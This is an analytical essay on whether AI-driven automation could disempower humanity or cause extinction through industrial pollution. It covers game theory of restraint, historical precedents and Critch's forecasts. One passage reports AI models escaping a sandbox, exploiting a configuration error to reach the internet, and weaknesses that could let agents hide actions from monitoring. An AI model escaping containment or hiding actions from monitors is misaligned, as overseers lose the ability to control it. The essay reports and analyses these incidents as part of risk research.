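Steady-state economists argue that the use of energy and materials should stop growing and stay within what the Earth can support. Their view comes partly from the work of the economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen. As *Econophysics and the Entropic Foundations of Economics* explains, he described the economy as a process that turns useful energy and materials into waste that no one can fully recover. Sunlight brings in new energy, but at a limited rate.

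Rollo, who works for the Center for the Advancement of the Steady State Economy, calls AI risk "the apex of growth mania". He blames a culture that pursues growth for its own sake and expects new technology to be harmless. He also cites the writer Michael Harvey's hope that resource shortages might stop the technology industry from merging people with machines.

Shortages are slowing AI now. The IEA reports long waits for gas turbines and grid connections, and a shortage of memory chips that it expects to last until at least the end of 2027. But firms are investing heavily to end these shortages, and the physical limits in the table would affect people before machines. Harvey's hope is therefore reasonable for the next few years, but it would be a poor defence against a mature machine economy.

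Murphy also makes an economic argument for limits. Suppose half the economy depends on physical resources that have stopped growing, while the whole economy grows tenfold every century. Physical goods would make up 5% of the economy after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. Murphy thinks this is absurd, because food would be so cheap compared with incomes that one person could buy it all and raise the price.

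Abbot and Malani are more optimistic because people can get more value from the same resources. Television, for example, lets millions watch a play that only a theatre audience could once have seen. This could keep incomes growing for a long time, but a better television wouldn't help someone who couldn't afford food. If AI left most people poor and a few owners extremely rich, Murphy's buyer would be more plausible than he seems.

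A strict limit on total energy use would prevent the dangers of explosive growth, including deadly waste heat and solar panels on every field. It would do less to curb pollution that builds up. Even if the economy stopped growing, burning coal, oil and gas at today's rate would warm the planet by 6 °C in about 280 years, if the fuel lasted.

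## Why would people not stop it?

A tax on smoke or a cap on energy use protects people only if someone imposes it, and governments have often delayed such limits for decades after learning of a danger. A country that acts alone can lose business while others keep polluting. People may depend on the industry that harms them, the harm may be so gradual that nobody feels responsible, and the industry may help write its own rules. None of these obstacles requires AI, so history offers some evidence of how strong they are.

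### When does it pay to hold back?

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to restrain their automated industry or let it race. A country gains 6 units by racing, but its pollution does 4 units of damage to each country. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 0, 0 | −4, 2 |
| A races | 2, −4 | −2, −2 |

If B restrains, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A loses 2 by racing and 4 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and lose 2, when both could have restrained and lost nothing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Competing firms can face it as well as countries.

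With other numbers, restraint can be stable. If both countries restrain, each still gets 0 in every row below.

| Case | Race alone | Restrain alone | Both race | Stable outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of 4 | 2 | −4 | −2 | Both race |
| Damage of 7 | −1 | −7 | −8 | Both restrain |
| Damage of 4, and a country that restrains imposes a penalty of 3 on one that races | −1 | −4 | −2 | Both restrain or both race |
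| Damage of 7, but governments count only a third of it | 3.7 | −2.3 | 1.3 | Both race |

In the second row, a country that races loses more from the damage to itself than it earns, so it holds back even without a treaty. In the third, where the penalty might be a trade ban, neither country gains by being the first to race, or by being the first to stop once both are racing.

The last row shows a possible effect of displacement. The damage is as bad as in the second row, but the people who suffer it have so little influence that their governments ignore most of it. As a result, each government would rather both race than both hold back, so neither would want a treaty even if somebody offered to enforce it. With these numbers, this happens when governments count less than about 43% of the damage.

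Countries also make this choice repeatedly, which makes restraint easier to sustain. In the first table, suppose each country restrains itself until it catches the other racing, and then races forever. A country that cheats gains 2 a year until it is caught and loses 2 a year afterwards. If both governments value each year 10% less than the one before, cheating is worthwhile only if it stays hidden for at least seven years. But the threat of retaliation won't deter a country that can gain a permanent lead by cheating, which is what many people fear about advanced AI.

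People disagree about how much a country would lose by slowing its AI development alone. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If US companies held back each new model for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to learn from it, so the gap might hardly change. But the forecaster Eli Lifland argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. Both could be right, since a country might be able to slow down alone for months but not for years.

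### Business that can move

In one version of Critch's production-web story, countries with loose rules attract the automated companies, so strict countries loosen theirs. Something similar has happened with taxes. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% today, partly because governments competed for investment.

Competition can also push standards up. California set strict limits on car exhaust, carmakers met them because they wanted to sell cars there, and other states later adopted the same limits. Political scientists call this the California effect. It depends on customers whom firms don't want to lose, so people without incomes couldn't produce it. But a country could still set conditions for using its ore, ports or land if automated companies needed them.

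### Tobacco and oil

Doctors published strong evidence that smoking causes lung cancer in 1950. From 1954, American tobacco companies ran a long campaign to make the evidence look uncertain, and in 1969 one of their executives wrote that "doubt is our product". The industry had money for lobbying and research, many of its customers were addicted, and governments collected tax on every packet. Deaths came decades after the first cigarette, so no single sale looked like the cause.

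Taxes, lawsuits, smoking bans and public health campaigns eventually helped cut the share of American adults who smoke from about 42% in 1965 to about 11%. But tobacco still kills more than seven million people a year worldwide.

Oil has been harder to limit. Exxon's scientists projected global warming quite accurately in the late 1970s and early 1980s, and the company later paid for efforts to cast doubt on climate science. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, yet carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by about two-thirds. Lobbying explains only part of this. Whole cities grew up around the car, and farmers need diesel to harvest their crops, so voters punish politicians who make fuel expensive. A country that burns less oil pays the whole cost but shares the benefit with the rest of the world, as in the first row of the table.

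The oil case fits the argument about AI better than the tobacco case does, because people can live without cigarettes. Someone whose food, medicine and income all come through automated companies can't easily vote to shut those companies down.

### Ozone and lead

Governments did much better with chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned about them in 1974. Many Americans stopped buying spray cans that contained them, and in 1978 the US government banned most such cans. Manufacturers resisted wider limits for years. In 1985, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which every country eventually joined.

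The payoffs were unusually favourable. US officials estimated that even if the United States gave up the gases alone, preventing skin cancer would be worth far more to the country than the cost, which puts it in the second row of the table. The treaty also restricted trade in the gases with countries that stayed out, as in the third row, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. A few chemical companies made most of the gases and could also sell the substitutes.

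Removing lead from petrol also succeeded, but much more slowly. In 1924, workers at American plants that made the lead additive died of lead poisoning. Sales paused, then resumed after a government committee found no grounds for a ban. Industry paid for most of the research on the subject for the next four decades. The United States began cutting lead in the 1970s. By then carmakers also wanted unleaded petrol, because lead ruined the catalytic converters they were fitting to meet new exhaust rules. Between the late 1970s and about 1990, the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than three-quarters. In 2021, Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars.

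Even the quick success took 13 years from the first warning to a treaty. In that time, an industry would grow to about 1.5 times its original size at 3% a year, but to 30 times at 30% a year.

### What displaced people would be missing

AI would leave in place some of the conditions that made these successes possible, and it could strengthen one of them by helping to invent cheap substitutes. The harm would probably still reach powerful people, as ultraviolet light and leaded air did.

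Public pressure to protect the environment might not survive if AI makes people economically unnecessary. Boycotts of spray cans helped to protect the ozone layer, and votes for clean air helped to reduce pollution. People displaced by AI might have neither the money nor the political influence to do the same. Somebody also has to fund scientists who are willing to report bad news about a large industry.

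Cheap substitutes don't solve every problem either. Refrigerators can use other gases and cars can run on unleaded petrol, but if machines and people need the same farmland, one of them has to do without it. The Montreal Protocol is therefore an encouraging precedent for restricting poisons, but a poor one for settling competition over land.

### Why institutions neglect slow dangers

People can fail to prevent a disaster even while they have jobs and votes. Andrew Leigh, an economist who serves in the Australian government, explained why in a lecture, the Australian Treasury's *The economics of human extinction* (2026). If M is the effort someone makes to reduce the risk of extinction, then

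marginal social benefit of M > marginal private benefit of M.

Whoever works to reduce the risk from AI gets only a small part of the benefit. Australia, for example, has about one three-hundredth of the world's people. If its government paid for a measure that made everyone on Earth equally safer and counted only the benefit to Australians, it would ignore more than 99% of the total benefit. Each country therefore has a reason to wait for others to pay.

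Leigh gives four more reasons. Future people have the most to lose from extinction, but they can't vote, sue or buy protection. Firms profit from powerful technology, while the benefits of safeguards go largely to rivals and later generations. Officials can estimate the risk of a house fire from long records, but they have no such records for extinction and may underestimate its risk. And a government's response to a flood appears on the evening news, but it has nothing to show voters when it prevents a disaster.

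He also cites calculations by Charles Jones. In some of them, it is worth spending 1% of GDP a year to reduce the existential risk from AI, even if future generations are given no weight. In Jones's baseline case, the figure is above 8%. On these estimates, people alive today would benefit from more prevention.

Leigh is mainly concerned with superintelligence and engineered pandemics. People would have more time to measure slow industrial damage, so uncertainty should be less of an obstacle, but the problem of who pays would be just as serious.

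*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that policy myopia, which means attending to visible crises while ignoring larger dangers that are harder to see, eventually destroys people's ability to govern at all. Suppose a water agency uses AI that ranks problems by how much attention they attract. The agency spends its money on a burst main rather than a slowly emptying aquifer. It keeps sending its groundwater experts to emergencies until they leave, and after some years nobody there can tell whether the AI's ranking makes sense. The agency then has to keep following the ranking, even if it reflects priorities that people set decades earlier and no longer hold.

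Sahoo calls these stages salience capture, capacity cascade and value lock-in, and argues that each makes the others worse. In his simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards, such as procedures for contesting decisions, delay this to 25–35 years but don't prevent it.

The simulation shows that such a spiral is possible, but its timing depends on how strongly the model links the three stages. Real institutions have some protection against it. Many central bankers, for example, serve long terms so that they can ignore the week's headlines. Public attention can also help with a slow danger. The ozone hole let people picture a problem that had been an argument about chemistry.

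### Would AI advisers help?

If AI is as capable as the argument assumes and does what people ask, people could ask it what is happening to their air and how to stop it. An AI adviser could trace a poison to the factory that released it and explain the danger to each voter in their own language. It could also negotiate for a million people downstream at almost no cost, which would remove much of the difficulty Coase saw in bargaining. Governments could use AI to watch one another's factories and discover cheating within weeks instead of years.

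This objection is strong if people would fail because they don't understand what is happening, but weaker if they would understand and still be unable to agree. In the first payoff table, both governments know all the payoffs and race anyway. Better advice might help them design a penalty that changes the payoffs, but they would still have to impose it. Exxon had capable advisers, but their forecasts did little to change what the company sold.

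The most capable AI advisers may also work for somebody else. A smelter's owner can ask his AI to find a gap in the pollution rules, and an obedient AI will do so. A villager with a free assistant would face a company with thousands of better ones. Even a perfectly loyal adviser can't give her a vote that counts or a product to withhold. AI advice would therefore do the most good early, while people can still act on it.

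### Companies that said they wanted to slow down

Restraint in developing AI, which was tested in 2026, faces pressures similar to those on restraint in pollution. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make slowing down possible, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

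Some companies held back anyway. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. It paused again in September after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI then had AI agents try to break out of its systems, fixed the flaws they found and resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported more weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards,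 but the reviewers hadn't verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It says no incident prompted the delay, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new model to research the capabilities of the next one. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that chief executive Dario Amodei calls these steps experiments, not permanent commitments.

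These pauses are evidence that a firm can hold back alone despite competition. But they lasted days or weeks, and the companies could end them whenever they liked. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez cites a rule OpenAI adopted in 2025 that lets it relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. She also says that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether its Astra model was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

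Amodei believes competition can also improve safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice had made them choose Anthropic. He writes that after a few such conversations, the other companies become much more interested in that practice. This is believable, but it works because AI companies compete for scarce researchers. If AI did most of the research, companies would have less reason to care what a recruit thought.

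He doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, so he wants the law to require compliance. He also opposes stopping AI development entirely, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first.

Amodei's critics suspect that the industry would shape such a law to suit itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios article, quotes the White House adviser David Sacks, who calls the plan "regulatory capture" because large companies could afford its costs and startups couldn't. Dave Karpf, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slower pace. Both suspicions are reasonable, but unlike tobacco companies, which had every reason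 to prefer no rules, a company that asks for binding law is at least offering the government some power over it.

So far the government has mostly declined that power. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord that Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes as a single page. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside auditors and review by a board committee. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though President Trump called it "morally binding", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

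On 3 December, the companies agreed with officials to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These deadlines make it easier to see whether the companies keep their promises, but there is still no penalty if they don't. The accord also concentrates on dangers such as hacking and biological threats, so a company could honour all of it while replacing its workers and polluting a river.

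The United States and China agreed in September to hold talks on "super intelligence", as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share ways of testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. These measures don't limit what either country builds, but sharing tests and reporting incidents would make it easier to check a limit if the two countries later agreed on one.

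### The pause in Texas

Texas is a more direct test, because people there tried to restrain the industry's use of power and water. Opposition to data centres had grown all year among both Republicans and Democrats. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott halted grid approvals until the state audited the projects, as Cobler (2026) reported in *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*.

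The first order had large gaps. The grid operator, ERCOT, said it could stop only projects that wanted at least 75 megawatts from its grid. KERA News' *Gov. Abbott orders TCEQ to pause environmental permits for data centers* (2026) reports that this left out smaller data centres, those with their own power plants and those in parts of Texas outside ERCOT's grid. On 21 September, Abbott closed some of these gaps by also pausing air and water permits.

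In October, campaigners noticed that some construction permits were still going through. The state's environmental agency suspended them, shut down its automated filing system and made developers submit paper applications for staff to review, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*. An institution that has automated a decision can evidently return it to people if it still has staff who know how to make that decision.

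Abbott lost the election on 3 November to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised to keep the pause until lawmakers passed new rules. Voters had many reasons to choose between them, so data centres may not have decided the result. Later that month, the environmental agency resumed processing permits after Abbott's office told it that ERCOT had finished collecting information about the effects on communities, though ERCOT hadn't yet published its findings. SpaceX soon received an air permit for a planned $24 billion data centre, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*.

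KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026) reports that about 95% of the projects in the audit answered ERCOT's questions, but by 3 December only six of more than 400 had indicated they would let it publish their individual answers. ERCOT planned to finish the audit a week later. Hinojosa takes office in January and has promised an immediate moratorium, which leaves developers a few weeks to get permits under the old rules.

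## How likely is this outcome?

People in Texas slowed one industry for a few months, which is weak evidence about whether people everywhere could restrain a much more powerful one. Critch thinks they will probably fail and die as a result, and in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* he gives humanity about a 15% chance of surviving the development of AI.

### Where Critch's 85% comes from

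| Outcome | Probability | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction after people lose control of one of the first AGI systems | 35% | 28 of the 35 points fall before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040 |
| Extinction through industrial dehumanization | 50% | 40 of the 50 points fall between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths between 2040 and 2050 |
| Survival | 15% | |

The periods up to 2030 and from 2030 to 2040 refer to when extinction would become unavoidable, and the deaths would come later. The 40 percentage points are 80% of 50%. An earlier version of the post, quoted in the comments, gives 44% because of an arithmetic error.

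Critch's two probabilities can be added because the outcomes they cover don't overlap. He counts any extinction that follows a loss of control under the 35%, even if automated industry causes it.

Critch's industrial forecast is more pessimistic than it looks. By his numbers, humanity avoids losing control of AI in 65 cases out of 100, but then dies out in 50 of those 65. Even if people solved the problem of controlling AI, they would still have a 77% chance of extinction.

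He bases his forecast of when AGI will arrive on years of AI research and over a decade of private forecasting practice. In 2024, he gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2025 and an 80% chance of arriving before the end of 2029. Other people can't check how well his private forecasts turned out.

Critch's main reason for the 50% is that a small but increasingly powerful minority will accept human extinction. He doesn't show how he derives the number from that minority, so a reader who thinks the minority is ten times smaller can't work out how much lower the 50% should be. He also asks readers to treat the 85% as a forecast they can help to change, and says he works in healthcare partly to change it himself.

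### Would something else kill people first?

The reader who questioned Critch about timing thought that technology able to replace all industry would also make attack much easier than defence. On this view, something quicker would kill everyone before industrial dehumanization could.

Critch replied that the industrial route can take until 2050. But a longer period also gives other dangers more time. Suppose the industrial route takes 15 years, and each year there is a 5% chance that something quicker kills everyone. Humanity would then have only a 46% chance of surviving long enough for industry to cause its extinction. At 1% a year the chance would be 86%, and at 10% it would be 21%. For Critch's 77% to be right, the yearly risk from everything quicker would have to stay below about 1.7%, even if industrial dehumanization were otherwise certain.

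The risk could be that low. Several governments have had nuclear weapons for decades without destroying humanity, and AI would help defenders too. But Critch's three figures add up to 100%, which leaves no separate share for a deliberate catastrophe such as an engineered plague. He could count war under the industrial route, since he lists armed conflict among its causes. Part of that route's 50% would then come from weapons instead of pollution or hunger.

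The objection gives good reason to doubt how Critch divides up his 85%, but little reason to lower the total, since a quick death from a new weapon is no better than a slow one from pollution. It also gives little reason to doubt the milder outcomes, because people could lose their political influence within a few years, before weapons or pollution killed anyone.

### Multiplying the steps

The argument has five steps, from machines replacing most human work to people being unable to enforce a correction. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the steps before it have happened, the chance of all five is 0.5^5, or about 3%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 95% it is 77%.

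The last figure happens to equal the 77% implied by Critch's forecast, so anyone who reached that forecast through these five steps alone would have to be about 95% sure of each one. That much confidence is hard to justify for the environmental step, which requires either extremely fast growth or damage that builds up for a long time, and for the political step, since people have sometimes restrained harmful industries.

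The estimate for each step should assume that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose someone instead gives each of the five steps a 50% chance on its own. Multiplying these gives a 3% chance of all five, which is right only if the steps are independent. If, for example, each step after the first has a 90% chance when the previous one has happened and a 10% chance when it hasn't, each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is 0.5 × 0.9^4, or 33%.

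Some of the steps probably do depend on one another in this way. For instance, people who have lost their economic leverage are less able to enforce a correction. But one step can also make another less likely. If millions of people lost their jobs within a year, they might vote for strict limits on automation while their votes still counted.

The result can also depend on how many steps someone divides the story into. If each step gets 80%, five steps give 33% and ten give 11%, even if the story is the same. Smaller steps should get higher probabilities because less can go wrong in each. For example, if an 80% step is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 89%.

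A single chain of steps leaves out other routes to the same outcome. If two independent routes each had a 33% chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 55%. Real routes would share some steps, since both a closed loop of companies and a group of indifferent owners would first need machines that can replace most workers. If the two routes shared their first two steps and each had three more of its own, with every step at 80%, the chance of at least one happening would be 49%.

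Permanent disempowerment requires fewer steps than extinction through pollution. People could lose their work, their leverage and their ability to reverse the change without any environmental damage. If each of these three losses had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be about 51%. The 80% figure is only an example, but if the general argument is right, disempowerment is still more likely than extinction.

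### What surveys measure

In 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, using several differently worded questions about extreme risks. In one, they asked for the probability that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 researchers who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The mean is much higher because some researchers gave very high estimates. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers surveyed gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction.

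The quoted question covers every way AI could cause the outcome. A researcher who answered 5% might have been thinking of a takeover, a plague or a slow loss of influence, so her answer is only an upper limit on the probability she would give any one of them. The question also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment. Someone who expects people to live comfortably without any power could give the same answer as someone who expects everyone to die.

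Critch's 50% for industrial extinction alone is ten times the median researcher's estimate for all causes combined, including disempowerment. The researchers aren't necessarily better judges of this route. Knowing how to train a language model is little help in predicting what a government will do when it no longer needs taxpayers, though neither Critch nor the researchers have seen such a government.

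Answers also depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that a Harvard audience, asked a similar question before the event, gave a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. People who attend an event about extinction are probably more worried than most. The organisers also added a note about AI development continuing "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from instead of a blank space.

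Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models from 33 developers the researchers' question. Kauk also asked each model to choose the most likely cause from four categories, including loss of control and competition. Surveys of people would be more useful if they asked about causes in this way, though "competition" would still be too broad to separate an arms race from an economy that no longer needs people. The models' answers add very little evidence about the risk itself because, as Kauk warns, they aren't independent judgements and probably echo published expert polls in the training data.

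*The AI Risk Spectrum* collects estimates of the probability of "doom" that range from 0% for the investor Marc Andreessen to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Many of these people didn't give a time frame, and they meant different things by "doom". Two people who agree about the future could therefore give different numbers if one counts permanent disempowerment as doom and the other counts only extinction.

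Forecasting panels have an advantage over surveys because researchers can score their earlier predictions. In 2021, the machine learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters how well AI would do on a set of competition mathematics problems a year later. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, they predicted a score of 12.7%, and the actual score was 50.3%. Their prediction was closer for a broad test of knowledge, where they expected 57.1% and the result was 67.5%. In a later round, forecasters again expected too little progress, and AI experts expected even less.

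These mistakes are a reason to distrust confident claims that machines will take many decades to replace most workers. They are much weaker evidence about the later steps, because a forecaster who misjudged how well AI would do on a mathematics test may still be right about whether voters will put up with poisoned water. A panel could forecast each step of this route separately, including the chance that a government will be able to shut down a polluting industry after most of its citizens have lost their wages.

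### Assessments without a number

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, by Ze Shen Chin, maps how six kinds of risk could lead to harm but assigns no probabilities. It treats gradual loss of control and environmental damage as separate risks. In the first, many AI systems displace workers and no single system is to blame. In the second, data centres use electricity from fossil fuels, and the emissions harm people who have nothing to do with AI.

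Critch's argument combines the economic and environmental risks, but Chin's environmental flowchart covers only harm from the energy that AI itself uses, so it leaves out an automated steel industry or solar panels on farmland. Chin notes that real risks interact and that each flowchart shows only one possible scenario. The flowcharts are useful for finding places to intervene, such as cleaner power for data centres or income support for people who lose their jobs, but they don't give a combined probability.

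*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, also gives no number. It does show how someone could leave gradual disempowerment out of an estimate by mistake. The total risk of a permanent disaster is

chance of a catastrophe × chance that the loss is permanent if one happens + chance of permanent loss without a catastrophe.

Here a catastrophe means sudden or gradual harm on the scale of a whole civilisation. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a catastrophe and, if one happens, a 10% chance that humanity never recovers. The chance of an unrecoverable catastrophe is then 1%. If there is also a 5% chance that people permanently lose their influence without a catastrophe, the total risk is 6%. Someone who considered only wars, plagues and collapses would miss most of the risk in this example.

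The Sienickis also set a high standard for claims about extinction. People live in many different places, and some depend much less than others on modern infrastructure. Industry could destroy a civilisation and still leave survivors who farm or fish in remote areas. An argument for extinction has to explain why all of them die too. If that is a sixth step with an 80% chance, the combined probability falls from 33% for five such steps to 26%.

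They ask for similar care with the word "permanent". A society that hasn't recovered after 50 years might still recover after 100.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers some of the evidence for the earlier steps. According to the Sienickis, the report says that AI could speed up AI research but stresses that the size of the effect is uncertain. It also describes current systems as limited on long and complex tasks. This evidence is relevant to how soon machines could replace most human work, but much less so to who would receive the profits or whether a court would still enforce pollution laws.

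### Would people really accept it?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that gradual scenarios are unlikely because they leave out the ways people would respond. Jedlička examines the paper by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which smaller harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. He says the two papers describe feedback that makes matters worse but neglect feedback that could slow or reverse the process.

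People act on what they think a technology will do, as well as on what it has done. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, where customers who expect a bank to fail withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A prediction about AI might have the opposite effect. If enough people believed that AI would make them powerless, they might prevent that while they still had power.

He calls such a turning point a "social singularity", which happens when people's expectations about advanced AI become strong enough to change how companies develop it or governments regulate it, possibly before the AI exists. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose incomes depend on the industry, and radicals who have lost their jobs or independence to it. Many of the people at risk are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier displaced workers. When Hollywood writers went on strike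 in 2023, for example, their demands included limits on AI.

Jedlička also expects countries to take different paths. Europe has stronger labour protections than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control how companies there use AI. An early decision in one country can have lasting effects. Britain settled its conflict over railway gauges with a law in 1846, and the Union's victory in the American Civil War helped a single gauge replace more than twenty. A law on whether machines may own property could similarly decide whether anything like Critch and Tsimerman's scenario is possible.

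This is a serious criticism of the last step in the argument. If each of the five steps has an 80% chance, the total is 33%. If people fail to enforce a correction only 40% of the time, the total falls to 16%. The fight over data centres in Texas also fits Jedlička's account better than one in which the public hardly notices.

But resistance lowers the risk only if it succeeds. The Luddites broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers broke threshing machines in the 1830s. Jedlička himself says the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived. Those workers were still needed elsewhere in the economy, whereas people displaced by AGI might not be. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that they do consider resistance, and expect automated police and soldiers to make it less effective. Jedlička thinks they give resistance too little space, but he doesn't show that they are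 wrong about who would win.

Conflict can also make the outcome worse. Jedlička acknowledges that a failed uprising may strengthen the government that put it down, and Critch expects armed conflict to be one of the ways people die. Expecting automation can also speed it up, for example if students stop training for professions they think AI will take over.

Differences between countries make worldwide disempowerment less likely but may make worldwide pollution more likely. Suppose the United States, China and Europe each have an independent 50% chance of losing control of their automated industry. The chance that all three lose control is 12.5%, so people would probably keep their influence somewhere. But the chance that at least one does is 87.5%, and one region's industry might be enough to ruin the climate for everyone. Jedlička's point is therefore stronger against disempowerment than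 against pollution.

Jedlička also moves too quickly from arguing that events are unlikely to unfold exactly as a scenario describes to calling the scenario's outcome unlikely. Any detailed story about the future will probably get some details wrong. Critch would expect competition to bring a society back to the same path after a strike or a new law. Jedlička gives good reasons to doubt this, but he doesn't estimate how often resistance would succeed. He also grants that events could follow a gradual scenario for a long time before a sudden revolt interrupted them.

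### Could anyone test the argument in time?

*The AI Risk Spectrum* describes the Collingridge dilemma, a general difficulty with new technology. Early on, people can still change a technology but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, they depend on it so much that changing it is difficult and expensive.

The five-step calculation has the same difficulty. The table shows how the chance of all five steps happening changes as each one comes true, for people who started with different views.

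| Steps that have already happened | 50% per step | 80% per step | 95% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 33% | 77% |
| One | 6% | 41% | 81% |
| Two | 13% | 51% | 86% |
| Three | 25% | 64% | 90% |
| Four | 50% | 80% | 95% |

Someone who initially put the chance of this outcome at 3% would raise it only to 25% after the first three steps, in which machines replace most workers, people lose their leverage and firms turn to producing for one another. She might reasonably wait for more evidence. But by the fourth step, industry would already be destroying farmland or drinking water, and she would have to rely entirely on people's remaining ability to stop it.

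Early evidence, such as a falling labour share, is also hard to interpret, because it could appear whether or not people keep control of their governments. Suppose someone gives the argument a 20% chance of being right. If she then sees something that is twice as likely if the argument is right as if it is wrong, she should raise her estimate to 33%. If the observation is equally likely either way, she shouldn't change her estimate.

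Evidence about the last step would be more useful, and people can collect some of it before the other steps happen. The Sienickis suggest measuring, for example, how often people detect a dangerous process while they can still do something about it, how often they stop it once they detect it, and how often they restore what it has damaged.

Suppose inspectors detect 90% of dangerous industrial releases in time, and authorities stop 80% of those. The other 28% of all releases do damage. If people can repair the damage in three-quarters of these cases, 7% of all releases cause lasting harm. Researchers could compare these rates between places where companies depend heavily on local workers and places where they don't. If enforcement worked equally well in both, people's economic leverage would matter less than the argument assumes. If enforcement was consistently worse where companies needed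 few workers, even after accounting for differences in income and government, the argument would be stronger.

A city could test whether its staff can still take back control from AI, for example by running its water system without AI for a week. Success wouldn't prove that a whole country could do the same after decades of dependence, especially if a powerful company opposed the attempt. But a failed test would show that people had lost control while the city could still hire and train staff to regain it.

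## What could preserve human influence?

Most proposals for protecting people would require more from governments than a week-long test of a water system would, and they would prevent different steps in the argument from happening.

| What would go wrong | What might prevent it |
|---|---|
| Machines replace most human work | Laws that keep people in certain roles, slower automation |
| People lose their income and leverage | Public wealth funds, dividends, taxes on AI |
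| Firms produce mainly for one another | Stronger health care, farming and education |
| Industry ruins land, water or air | Pollution taxes, fixed limits |
| People can't enforce a correction | Oversight of automated companies, shutdown tests, better democratic processes |

### Owning part of the machines

If income shifts from workers to the owners of machines, the public could own some of the machines. A government could put money into a fund that buys shares and gives everyone part of the return. Alaska has done this with oil money and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Its fund holds $83 billion, or about $112,000 per resident, and paid each resident $1,000 in 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that some Alaskans spend the dividend on tyres or a holiday, while others depend on it because food and fuel cost so much there.

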